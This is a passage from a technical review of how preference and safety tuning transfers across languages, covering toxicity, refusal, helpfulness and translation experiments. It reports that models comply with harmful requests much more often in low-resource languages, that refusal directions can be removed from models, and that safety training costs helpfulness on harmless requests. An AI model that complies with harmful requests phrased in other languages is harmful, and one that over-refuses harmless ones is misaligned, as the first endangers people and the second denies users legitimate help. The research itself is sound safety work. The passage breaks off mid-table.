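The formula shows how an English update can do this. Suppose a training step lowers a neuron's activation on an English text with vector $x_{\text{en}}$. The gradient of $k_j \cdot x_{\text{en}}$ with respect to the key vector is $x_{\text{en}}$ itself, so the step changes the key by $-c\,x_{\text{en}}$ for some positive $c$. On a text in another language, with vector $x_L$, the neuron's input then changes by

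$$-c\; x_{\text{en}} \cdot x_L$$

This is the inner product from the one-step rule, applied to a single neuron. If a Spanish insult has nearly the same vector as its English translation, the neuron's input drops almost as much in Spanish as in English. If the Korean version's inner product with the English text is a quarter of the English text's inner product with itself, the drop is a quarter as large.

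The evidence for this account comes almost entirely from mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights. Li and colleagues could not assign a toxic theme to at least 12 of the 36 neurons, one of which mostly promotes single capital letters. The English classifier labeled 94% of held-out comments correctly, but about 90% of the comments were harmless, so always answering "harmless" would have done nearly as well. Its area under the ROC curve, which corrects for this imbalance, was 0.86. The interventions do show that the neurons influence toxicity in many languages. Their activations fell after DPO, which fits the idea that tuning works through them, but DPO also changed every other weight in the model. A stricter test would restore the old activations in the tuned model and check whether the toxicity came back.

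### Forecasting transfer from sentence matching

If transfer depends on how similarly a model represents two languages, a developer can measure that similarity before any tuning. Li and colleagues used bilingual sentence retrieval, which takes four steps on a new model:

1. Collect prompts with translations into each language of interest. The study used 200 toxic prompts from RTP-LX.
2. Run them through the untuned model and save one vector per sentence at every layer.
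3. For each foreign sentence, find the English sentence with the most similar vector, and count a success if it is the translation.
4. Average the success rate over the layers.

With 200 candidates, guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.

This accuracy correlated with the percentage drop in the toxicity of the worst continuation, with coefficients of 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 in BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 in Llama 2. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest accuracy and the largest drops in mGPT, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest.

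With only seventeen languages, the correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval around 0.73 runs from about 0.39 to 0.90, and the one around 0.59 from about 0.15 to 0.83. Even if the true correlation is 0.73, knowing a language's retrieval accuracy reduces the typical forecast error by only about a third compared with guessing the average for every language. A high correlation could also come mostly from the gap between the western European cluster and the rest, in which case retrieval accuracy would be of little use for predicting whether Dutch will do better than Italian.

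The cause is also uncertain. The languages at the bottom had the least text in mGPT's original training data, and most of them are not closely related to English. Errors by Perspective API in those languages could explain part of the pattern. Perspective API's coverage limited the study to languages with moderate or large amounts of text, so extending the trend to Yoruba or Tajik would be a guess.

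The score is therefore best used to decide which languages to test first. To predict the drop in toxicity from it, a developer would have to tune the model once, measure toxicity in several languages with reliable classifiers, and fit a line to the results. That line might not hold for another model or preference.

### Later attempts at detoxification in English

Nobody appears to have repeated the DPO experiment on models released since 2024. The closest follow-ups used other training methods, with much worse results.

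Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, fine-tuned models on 300 neutral sentences in one language, then asked them to complete toxic sentences in seven languages. Before fine-tuning, Aya Expanse 8B had an average toxicity of 23 on a scale of 0 to 100. Fine-tuning in Spanish lowered the average by 10.4 points and fine-tuning in German lowered it by 9.3, but fine-tuning in English raised it by 2.0. The largest increase after English fine-tuning was in Russian, where toxicity rose by 12.9 points.

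This need not contradict the earlier result. English training also raised toxicity in English, by 1.4 points, so there was no English improvement to transfer. The two experiments also used very different amounts of data, and the neutral sentences used for SFT include no toxic answers for training to make less likely. The experiment shows that English SFT can fail to detoxify a model, but it does not test whether successful preference tuning in English carries over to other languages.

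Knowledge editing, which alters selected weights to change how a model responds to particular inputs, has a clearer problem transferring to other languages. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested English edits against harmful prompts in other languages and found that most of the protection did not carry over. The main exception was Qwen2-7B with one of the editing methods. The prompts were attacks designed to elicit unsafe answers, so protection depended partly on the model refusing, which is harder to transfer than avoiding toxic language.

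### Refusing harmful requests

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-14B, a released chat model, complied with harmful requests. The rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Classifier errors could explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

Qwen2.5-14B went through several kinds of training, so these rates do not isolate the effect of English preference tuning. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier study that offers closer evidence. In that study, reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of training data but only 20% in languages with little. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested safety training on well-resourced languages alone. After this training, Qwen3-8B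 still gave unsafe answers to 5.9% of the prompts in one multilingual test and 23.4% in another. Gemma-2 9B, trained under the same restriction, gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of the prompts in the first test, so the results depend on the model as well as the data.

Differences between the languages tested partly explain why reduced toxicity transfers when refusal does not. Comparing toxicity in Spanish with refusal in Tajik changes both the task and the language, and Li and colleagues also found weaker effects in the languages least represented in mGPT's training data. But language cannot be the whole explanation, because they cite earlier work in which safety training against malicious instructions transferred poorly even to Chinese, one of the languages where English DPO did reduce toxicity.

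The tasks also make different demands. To avoid toxic text, a model only has to make certain words less likely as it writes, and a shared neuron can do that in many languages at once. To refuse, it must first connect a foreign request with the kind of harm it learned to refuse in English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined that connection in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the average internal vector for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones, giving a direction $r_{\text{en}}$. They computed the same difference $r_L$ for another language $L$ and then the share of the English signal that it retains:

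$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

A share of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language shift the model's state along the English direction as far as English ones do. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share for literal translations was under 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in half of the 12. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

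Oppong and colleagues also compared literal translations with versions that native speakers had rewritten to suit the local culture. Both shifted the model's state in almost the same direction, and neither retained much of the English signal, so the mismatch cannot be mainly due to translated prompts missing local ways of expressing harm. But the researchers did not train any models or score any answers, and a model could still refuse in Twi by some route other than the English direction.

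In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) located neurons in the attention layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B that influence refusals. The models were less safe in languages that shared fewer of these neurons with English. Disabling the shared neurons weakened refusals across the lower-resource languages, whereas disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. Like detoxification, safety in those languages seems to depend on how much their neurons overlap with those used for English, and the overlap is often small.

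The training method could also contribute, since much of the refusal evidence comes from models trained in several stages or with SFT. An experiment that used one model, one method and the same languages for both tasks would separate these explanations.

Adding the other languages to the training data is more dependable. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, trained Aya 23 8B on a mixture of safety and general data in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. SFT followed by DPO reduced harmful answers by 54.7% overall, and SFT alone, on the preferred answers, by 56.6%. The reduction was at least 37% in every language. Without an English-only run for comparison, it is unclear how much the extra languages contributed.

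Safety training can also make answers less useful, and this effect may be larger outside English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared safety-trained models with counterparts without safety training on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. In most of the five other languages, a judge preferred the answer from the model without safety training more often than in English. In many of these cases, the gain in safety was also smaller than in English. Developers should therefore test both harmless and harmful requests in each language.

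### General helpfulness in 23 languages

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison of methods for general answer quality. The experiments started from Aya 23 8B, a model trained to follow instructions in 23 languages but not yet preference-tuned. One set of runs used DPO on prepared pairs of answers, and the other used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an online method. In RLOO, the model writes two answers to each prompt during training, a reward model scores both, and training favours the higher-scoring one.

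The researchers did separate training runs on 50,000 prompts in English only, in five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) and in all 23 languages, plus a larger run with 230,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model's answers with the original model's on 200 prompts per language. The table shows each tuned model's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

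| Training data | Method | Languages not trained on | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | DPO | +2.0 | +18.5 |
| English, 50,000 | RLOO | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | DPO | +3.8 | +22.0 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | RLOO | +19.4 | +25.0 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | DPO | none left out | +8.0 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | RLOO | none left out | +16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | DPO | none left out | +26.5 |
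| 23 languages, 230,000 | RLOO | none left out | +18.0 |

Dang and colleagues read all four results for untrained languages as evidence of transfer, but the first, a 2.0-point gain from English-only DPO, is doubtful. With 200 prompts in each of 22 languages, the standard error of that gain would be about 1.4 points if all 4,400 comparisons were independent. It is probably larger, because the prompts are translations of the same 200 questions. English-only DPO may have had no effect on the other languages.

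The 19.4-point gain for RLOO with five languages is much harder to attribute to chance. The comparison with English-only training is not exact, because the English-only average covers 22 languages and the five-language average covers 18. But the averages over all 23 languages imply that the five training languages gained about 16 points, no more than the languages left out, so the improvement extended beyond the languages in the data.

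Part of the reason might be how the researchers made their preference pairs. Outside English, one answer was usually a machine translation and the other came directly from a multilingual model. The translated answer lost 91% of the time, so training on these pairs also pushes the model to avoid text that sounds translated, which English pairs cannot do. But DPO trains directly on those pairs and gained only 3.8 points in the untrained languages, so this cannot account for RLOO's much larger gain. Dang and colleagues suggest that learning from its own answers helps a model generalise beyond the training prompts. They also used different learning rates and KL penalties for the two methods, which could explain some of the difference.

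Training on other languages may also improve results in English. With all 23 languages and a fixed budget, only about 2,200 of the 50,000 prompts were English, yet the English win rate rose from 47.5 to 53.0% under RLOO. Under DPO it fell from 52.0 to 44.5%. Dang and colleagues conclude that interference between languages harms DPO more than RLOO. But with 200 English prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so either change could be noise. Raising the DPO budget to 230,000 prompts brought the English win rate to 57.5%, which suggests that any loss came from too little English data rather than from the other languages.

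Scores on standard benchmarks changed little. On multilingual MMLU, DPO raised the score by 0.3 points and RLOO lowered it by 0.2. On grade-school maths problems in several languages, DPO lowered the score by 0.5 points and RLOO by 1.5.

English-only DPO did better in a later experiment. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B after SFT and again after DPO on about 60,000 English preference pairs. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length because judges tend to favour long answers, rose by 8.2 points in English, 7.1 in Russian, 6.8 in French, 6.5 in German and 5.0 in Spanish. The gains in the other languages were between 61 and 86% of the English gain.

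The adjustment for length matters because average answer length almost doubled, but it may not remove the whole effect. Average scores on multilingual tests of science questions, common sense, knowledge and truthfulness all rose after DPO, so there was no sign of a general loss of ability. However, these averages include English, so a small loss in another language might not show up in them. Aya 23 started with much more multilingual training than this Llama model, so there may have been less for English preference data to improve.

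### Labelling other languages with an English-tuned model

Yang and colleagues also used the English-tuned model to produce preference data for other languages. The implicit reward, which measures how much tuning has raised or lowered an answer's probability, can label new pairs without human raters. Scoring an answer in another language, such as German, requires choosing which prompt to use.

In this method, the model writes ten German answers to each prompt. Each answer stays in German but is scored as a reply to the English version of the prompt, with an instruction to answer only in German placed before that prompt. After a deduction for length, the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the cycle repeats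 once.

To check the labels, the researchers compared them with GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language:

| How the reward scores an answer | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 71% | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Prompt and answer in the same language | 71% | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 71% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |

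Chance agreement is 50%, and with 100 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so the method's labels are better than chance but noisy. Translating the answers made the labels useless, perhaps because translation removes or alters the differences between answers.

The middle row also shows that a weak implicit reward signal in a language does not prove that the model's behaviour in that language is unchanged. English DPO had clearly improved this model's German answers, but its implicit rewards on German prompts agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts only 54% of the time. A developer using those rewards to track an English preference in German could miss the improvement.

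Two rounds of training on these labels raised the average length-adjusted win rate over the five languages from 12.3% to 18.2%. The English win rate also rose, from 17.2% to 21.2%, and scores on the multilingual benchmarks stayed level. In a separate run with lower-resource languages, the unadjusted win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. Some of these unadjusted gains may reflect length, since answers grew longer in the main run. The method also transfers whatever the English preferences favor to the other languages, including their mistakes.

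### Moral preferences in French and English

Very few pairs can be enough to change a preference. For *HISTOIRESMORALES*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) adapted 12,000 short English stories into French. Each story describes a situation with one moral and one immoral action, such as answering a parent's phone call or ignoring it. They used DPO to make Mistral 7B favour either the moral or the immoral actions, in one language at a time, and varied the number of pairs.

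Before tuning, the model found the moral action more probable in 44% of the English stories and 49% of the French ones. Tuning on 84 pairs was enough to shift this noticeably, and with 840 the model favoured the side it was tuned to prefer almost every time. It was slightly easier to influence in English than in French. These results measure only how probable the model finds a written sentence, so they do not show that it would give immoral advice.

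Leteno and colleagues report results only in the language they trained on, so the experiment is not evidence of transfer. A simple test would be to tune on the English versions of some of the parallel stories and measure the preference on the French versions of others. If transfer were strong, a few dozen unsuitable English pairs could also shift the model's moral preferences in French.

The study checked for side effects using MMLU in English. Scores stayed within about 0.6 points of the original 58.7%, regardless of the language and direction of training. Tuning on French stories therefore did little harm to the model's English knowledge, but this check cannot detect a loss in French.

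## Training in other languages: losses in English and in languages left out

A developer who trains a model in French, Hindi or Latvian needs to know whether it still behaves well in English, and what happens in languages it wasn't trained on. Few experiments leave English out of the training data altogether. One of them trained models to refuse harmful requests.

### Refusal training with and without English

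Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, began with versions of Llama 3.1 that had largely lost the ability to refuse, because other developers had removed the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues then used DPO to bring the refusals back. They had 2,889 training pairs in each of 12 European languages, and in every pair the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected one was meant to comply. They compared four mixtures:

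- balanced: all 12 languages (34,668 pairs)
- high-resource: English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese (17,334 pairs)
- English only (2,889 pairs)
- no English: the other 11 languages (31,779 pairs)

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer (1,400 requests per language) and accuracy on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. None of the mixtures included Korean.

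| Model | Training data | Harmful, English | Harmful, lower-resource | MMLU, English | MMLU, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 74.71 | 58.99 | 64.46 | 46.00 |
| 8B | balanced | 1.21 | 5.98 | 64.33 | 45.30 |
| 8B | high-resource | 0.57 | 3.85 | 64.51 | 45.77 |
| 8B | English only | 0.94 | 3.29 | 64.41 | 45.66 |
| 8B | no English | 2.50 | 2.89 | 64.48 | 45.45 |
| 70B | none | 81.14 | 68.69 | 80.89 | 67.22 |
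| 70B | balanced | 0.00 | 0.77 | 80.90 | 66.88 |
| 70B | high-resource | 0.43 | 5.18 | 80.89 | 66.96 |
| 70B | English only | 0.05 | 9.06 | 80.86 | 67.25 |
| 70B | no English | 2.36 | 2.86 | 80.94 | 67.00 |

Most of the refusal training carried over to English even without English pairs, but both models were less safe in English than when trained on any mixture that included it. Without English pairs, the 70B model gave about 33 harmful answers in 1,400, compared with none under the balanced mixture. This difference is too large to be chance.

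Leaving out the other languages hurt the 70B model more. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to 19.80% of the Slovenian requests and 13.54% of the Slovak ones, compared with 1.47% and 0.71% under the balanced mixture. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough. But for the 8B model, the balanced mixture was the worst of the four when averaged over all 12 languages (3.52%), and the one without English was the best (2.13%). The balanced mixture also had twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so its advantage in the 70B model may partly come from longer training.

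Transfer was much stronger here than in the refusal studies of African and Central Asian languages. The languages here are all European. Both models had also learned to refuse before someone removed that ability, so DPO may have restored the behaviour rather than taught it.

Knowledge hardly changed. English MMLU scores moved by at most 0.13 points, and no language lost more than 0.75. A second test did find losses. A judge model scored answers to 50 everyday writing tasks per language from 1 to 5, for fluency and for correctness (whether the answer did what the task asked). These are the 8B model's averages:

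| Training data | Fluency, high-resource | Fluency, lower-resource | Correctness, high-resource | Correctness, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.31 | 2.04 | 3.76 | 2.05 |
| balanced | 4.31 | 2.46 | 3.64 | 1.71 |
| high-resource | 4.19 | 2.46 | 3.32 | 1.59 |
| English only | 4.28 | 2.45 | 3.95 | 1.14 |
| no English | 3.52 | 1.09 | 3.52 | 1.63 |

Fluency fell sharply only when English was missing, but these figures are not very reliable. The no-English model's fluency score equals its correctness score in each of the six high-resource languages, and the same is true of the untrained model in each of the six lower-resource ones, so someone probably copied a column by mistake. The drop in Polish fluency from 3.43 to 1.30 is also hard to explain, because leaving out English removed only a twelfth of the data and none of the Polish pairs. In the 70B model, training without English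 lowered fluency in Polish (4.30 to 3.70) and Latvian (3.70 to 3.00) but raised it in German (4.07 to 4.90). The no-English mixture also had the best correctness of the four mixtures in the lower-resource languages.

### Training on one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages separately. Harmful answers in English fell from 74.71% to 1.14% after French-only training and to 3.93% after German-only training, but only to 26.57% after Lithuanian and 35.00% after Latvian. English-only training transferred much better to Latvian, where 6.16% of answers were harmful afterwards, compared with 8.07% after Latvian-only training.

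The study's figures give little support to its claim that transfer is more effective between related languages. Latvian and Lithuanian are closely related, but training in Lithuanian left Latvian at 13.79%, a worse result than training in English or French. Polish also improved more from training in English (2.04%) and French (2.26%) than in Czech (3.88%).

Some of this apparent safety may come from answers in the wrong language. Before training, the 8B model answered in the language of the request about 91% of the time. After training on the four mixtures, it did so only about 70 to 80% of the time. After French-only training, 1.87% of Slovak requests got a harmful answer, but only 7.6% of the answers were in Slovak. After Italian-only training, 25.32% got a harmful answer, and 78.6% of the answers were in Slovak. A refusal in another language serves a Slovak-speaking user poorly, even though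 it avoids the harmful content. The 70B model nearly always answered in the right language, except on Italian requests after training on the balanced mixture (86.1%).

### English scores when English stays in the data

Most multilingual methods keep English in the training data. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They translated 3,000 English preference pairs into one target language at a time and trained on 90% of the pairs in both languages. SFT+DPO trains on the pairs in each language separately. CLO trains the model to prefer a target-language answer to an English one.

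Their own method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO), ranks four answers to each target-language prompt. From best to worst, these are the good answer in the target language, the good English answer, the bad answer in the target language and the bad English answer. The ranking part of the loss is

$$\sum_{i \text{ above } j} w_{ij}\, \log\big(1 + e^{-(\hat r(y_i) - \hat r(y_j))}\big)$$

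where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Each term is the DPO loss for one pair of answers, multiplied by a weight $w_{ij}$. The weight depends on the answers' current ranks and on the difference between their assigned values of 9, 7, 5 and 4. The two target-language answers differ by 4 points and the two good answers by only 2, so the loss puts more weight on quality than on language. A further SFT term raises the probability of the best answer.

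The next table gives English win rates against an SFT-only model, on 805 questions and adjusted for answer length. The columns are the target languages, and 50% means no difference.

| Model | Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | SFT+DPO | 55.06 | 55.89 | 57.79 | 56.04 | 51.46 |
| Llama 2 | CLO | 57.46 | 53.49 | 55.30 | 53.41 | 53.22 |
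| Llama 2 | CRPO | 62.33 | 60.41 | 60.46 | 60.43 | 61.60 |
| Llama 3 | SFT+DPO | 57.71 | 60.31 | 56.23 | 58.06 | 56.98 |
| Llama 3 | CLO | 52.83 | 56.89 | 52.66 | 54.46 | 56.27 |
| Llama 3 | CRPO | 56.73 | 64.24 | 59.19 | 60.53 | 57.43 |
| Mistral | SFT+DPO | 61.30 | 58.44 | 63.31 | 51.73 | 47.65 |
| Mistral | CLO | 51.84 | 52.05 | 58.19 | 50.37 | 47.97 |
| Mistral | CRPO | 50.60 | 59.96 | 57.42 | 56.21 | 53.49 |

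English improved in 43 of the 45 runs. The two exceptions, both with Bengali, are within about 1.3 standard errors of 50%. But every run included English pairs, so the results don't show what would happen without them. They also can't show whether the SFT stage had already made English worse, because the runs are compared with the SFT model.

Keeping English in the data may not be enough if the training method is unsuitable. Lee and colleagues also tried PRO, an older ranking method, with the same training budget. English win rates with PRO, without the length adjustment, ranged from 10.62% (for Mistral trained towards Swahili) to 44.47%.

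### Training on the model's own answers

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tested whether preference data in a language works better than English data for that language. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six languages. EuroLLM-9B, a model built for European languages, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The chosen answer $y_c$ was the one with the highest score. The rejected answer $y_r$ was the one whose score lay closest to

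$$\mu - 2\sigma$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the 64 scores. This makes $y_r$ clearly worse than $y_c$ without always picking the very worst answer.

The table shows the change in EuroLLM-9B's average score on a set of tests in each language. "Translated" SFT trains the model to imitate answers from the original dataset, translated into the test language. "Own best" SFT trains it to imitate only its own highest-scoring answer in that language.

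| Test language | SFT, English | SFT, translated | SFT, own best | DPO, English | DPO, in-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −1.2 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | −1.0 | −2.9 | −1.7 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | −2.7 | −2.0 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −4.7 | −7.6 | +1.2 | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Dutch | −1.6 | −3.9 | −1.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

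In-language DPO beat English-only DPO in four of the six languages, but only the Italian difference is large (+3.6 against −0.7). Across the other five languages, English-only DPO did better by an average of 0.3 points. Almost all of the Italian gain comes from one test, the Italian MMLU, where the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. The Spanish loss also comes from one test, where the score fell from 63.4 to 53.1 while the other three rose. Shifts of about ten points on one test suggest a change in how the model formats its answers, though nobody has checked this. The table is weak evidence that a developer needs preference data in every language.

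SFT on translated answers did much worse than DPO. Zhang and colleagues argue that translation errors harm SFT more, because DPO only needs one answer to be better than the other. But their DPO answers weren't translated, since the model wrote its own in each language from translated prompts. Averaged over the six languages, scores changed by −3.6 points with SFT on translated answers, −0.9 with SFT on the model's own best answers and +0.9 with in-language DPO. Changing the source of the answers therefore accounts for about 60% of the 4.5-point difference between SFT on translated answers and DPO. The rest could come from the comparison with a rejected answer or from the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for SFT.

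SFT on English alone lowered EuroLLM's English score by 0.1 points, while SFT on all seven languages lowered it by 3.9. DPO on English alone lowered it by 0.4 points, and DPO on all seven languages raised it by 0.3. No experiment tested English after training only in another language. In Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were absent from the training data, SFT on all seven languages lowered scores by 5.2 to 8.2 points, while DPO raised them by 0.2 to 0.5. These three languages are closely related to ones in the training data, so the result may not extend to more distant languages such as Finnish.

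To test whether a model needs to be trained on its own answers, the researchers repeated EuroLLM's training with answers from the smaller model aya-3B. DPO on all seven languages then improved EuroLLM's scores by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 when it was trained on its own answers. The source of the answers mattered far more for SFT, where training EuroLLM to imitate the best answers in one language at a time lowered its scores by an average of 0.8 points with its own answers and 4.7 with aya-3B's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to which model generated the answers rather than to the answers' quality, but aya-3B is also a weaker model, so the experiment cannot separate the two.

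### A safety classifier that got worse in Chinese

A model can also get worse in a language that is in its training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a message is harmful and explain why. Because the model is a classifier rather than a chat model, its results may not carry over to open-ended answers.

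One study translated 1,000 English training examples into five languages, including Chinese. When the classifier judged a message correctly in one language and wrongly in another, the study used the correct reasoning as the chosen answer and the wrong reasoning as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs lowered the Chinese macro-F1 score, which gives the harmful and harmless classes equal weight, from 77.45 to 72.14 on a set of moderation examples from OpenAI and from 81.42 to 73.57 on ToxicChat. The English score rose from 77.40 to 78.48 on the OpenAI set but fell from 84.85 to 83.80 on ToxicChat, so the English gain may just be noise.

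Chen and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the model's probabilities on the correct examples. With this penalty, the Chinese scores were 76.83 and 82.32, close to their starting values. Both runs used the same data, so the loss came from how DPO used the examples rather than from missing Chinese data.

### Possible causes and how to test them

The simplest explanation for a loss in English is too little English training data. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, used SFT to teach a Hindi–English base model to follow instructions. With 20,000 Hindi examples and no English ones, the model scored 34.53% on an English instruction-following test. Adding 200,000 English examples raised that score to 50.84% and the Hindi score from 36.56% to 45.44%. But 100,000 Hindi examples alone brought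 the English score up to 45.68%, so much of the original gap came from too little training overall. A developer can test whether missing English data is the cause by replacing some of the target-language pairs with English ones while keeping the total number of pairs and training steps the same.

Noisy translations may also contribute to these losses. Paul and colleagues removed about half of their translated data as poor and then trained with SFT and DPO. The Hindi instruction-following score was 55.51% with the filter and 57.10% without it. Any benefit from cleaner data may have been offset by having less of it. In the refusal study, a reviewer judged only 63 of 100 rejected answers to be dangerous in both French and Latvian, but French training made English far safer than Latvian training did. Pairs whose rejected answer was not dangerous therefore cannot alone explain the Latvian result.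 A direct test would compare equal numbers of translated answers and native or on-policy answers to the same prompts.

A third possibility is that the gradients of different languages conflict. If a training step follows the sum of the source-language gradient $g_s$ and the target-language gradient $g_t$, then by the one-step rule the source-language margin changes in proportion to

$$g_s \cdot g_s + g_s \cdot g_t$$

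The first term comes from the source language's own pairs and is always positive, so when those pairs are in the training data, the margin falls only if the conflict is larger than this term. Without them, any conflict lowers the margin. Suppose $g_s$ has length 1, $g_t$ has length 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. The sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the English margin falls even though the data includes English pairs. Doubling the weight of the English pairs gives 2 − 1.5 = +0.5.

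Gradients from different languages do sometimes conflict. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) compared gradients while fine-tuning on eight languages, and found sustained instability in Llama 3 8B but only occasional sharp conflicts in Qwen3 8B. To check for conflict, a developer can compute the cosine similarity between gradients on small batches from each language during training, then train the affected language alone. If it improves alone but gets worse in the mixture, conflict is the likely cause. *CONGRAD* (2025) uses gradient similarity to filter multilingual preference pairs, and MPO targets the difference in reward margins between languages.

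Finally, the model may still have an ability but answer in the wrong language. German-only refusal training cut the share of German requests that the 8B model answered in German from 88.1% to 17.0%. Both answers in each training pair were in German, but the DPO loss depends only on the difference between them, so both can lose probability to a refusal in English. A developer should track the answer language and separately score the answers that are in the requested language.

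Training a model to answer in the right language can lower its accuracy on other tasks. In *TLPO* (2026), SFT raised the share of responses that passed a language check to 99.14% but lowered accuracy on other tasks more than any other method tested. DPO was less effective at correcting the answer language. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that ORPO, which combines SFT with a penalty on the rejected answer, made mixed-language text less probable than the other methods tested did.

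If the model no longer answers well in a language even when told to use it, retraining it in that language can show whether the ability is lost or only suppressed. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned bilingual models in English only and then retrained them in French. Models retrained early in the fine-tuning recovered their French almost at once, but those retrained much later took nearly as long as a model that had never seen French. A developer can save checkpoints during training, give each a short round of training in the weakened language, and compare how quickly they recover.

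### Choosing which languages to include

A reasonable starting mixture contains the source language and every language in which the preference has to hold. The developer should remove a language only if a run without it stays within the loss limits set before training, in that language and in the others. English is worth keeping even for a product that serves only Hindi speakers, since English data also improved Hindi results. A small share may be enough, since English improved under RLOO in the Aya experiments when it made up less than 5% of the data.

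If the budget can't cover every language, a cheap English-only run can show which languages to buy data for first. For the 70B refusal model, that would mean buying Slovenian and Slovak preference pairs before Spanish ones, because English-only training had already reduced harmful answers in Spanish to 0.21%. The Latvian and Lithuanian results show that a related language is not a safe substitute. Combinations absent from the data also need their own tests. In translation, instruction-following models forget most when neither language of a pair was in the fine-tuning data, according to *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025).

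This rule changes when the preference should not apply to a language. The bank that wants formal German and relaxed English advertising should not add English pairs that reward formality. It could instead add English pairs in which the chosen answer has the current relaxed style, and check that the German output is still formal.

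## Training on one translation direction: effects on the others

Translating English into German and German into English both require a model to understand the source and match its meaning in the other language, but only the first requires it to write good German. Training in one direction might therefore help the other or have no effect on it.

Bayes' rule suggests which part could carry over. Let $e$ be an English sentence, $g_w$ a good German translation and $g_l$ a worse one. If all of a model's probabilities were consistent with one another, then

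$$\log \frac{p(g_w \mid e)}{p(g_l \mid e)} = \log \frac{p(e \mid g_w)}{p(e \mid g_l)} + \log \frac{p(g_w)}{p(g_l)}$$

The term with $p(e \mid g)$ measures how likely the English sentence is given each German one, which also matters when translating German into English. The term with $p(g)$ measures how natural each sentence is as German. If $g_l$ is worse because it omits a clause, learning to avoid it could help the reverse direction, but if it is just clumsy German, the reverse direction would benefit little. However, a language model's probabilities need not satisfy this equation, so training in one direction can also leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

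### Which untrained directions survive fine-tuning

The most detailed evidence on untrained directions comes from SFT on translations rather than on preference pairs. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned five models on two datasets. The small one has 117,000 sentence pairs, which match English with Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. The large one has 54 million, which match English with Javanese, Malay or Tagalog. Both cover translation into and out of English.

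The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on the small dataset. COMET is a learned metric that predicts human ratings of translations, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Each cell gives the COMET score, followed by the share of outputs in the requested language.

| Directions tested | Before training | English instructions | Instructions in the output language |
|---|---|---|---|
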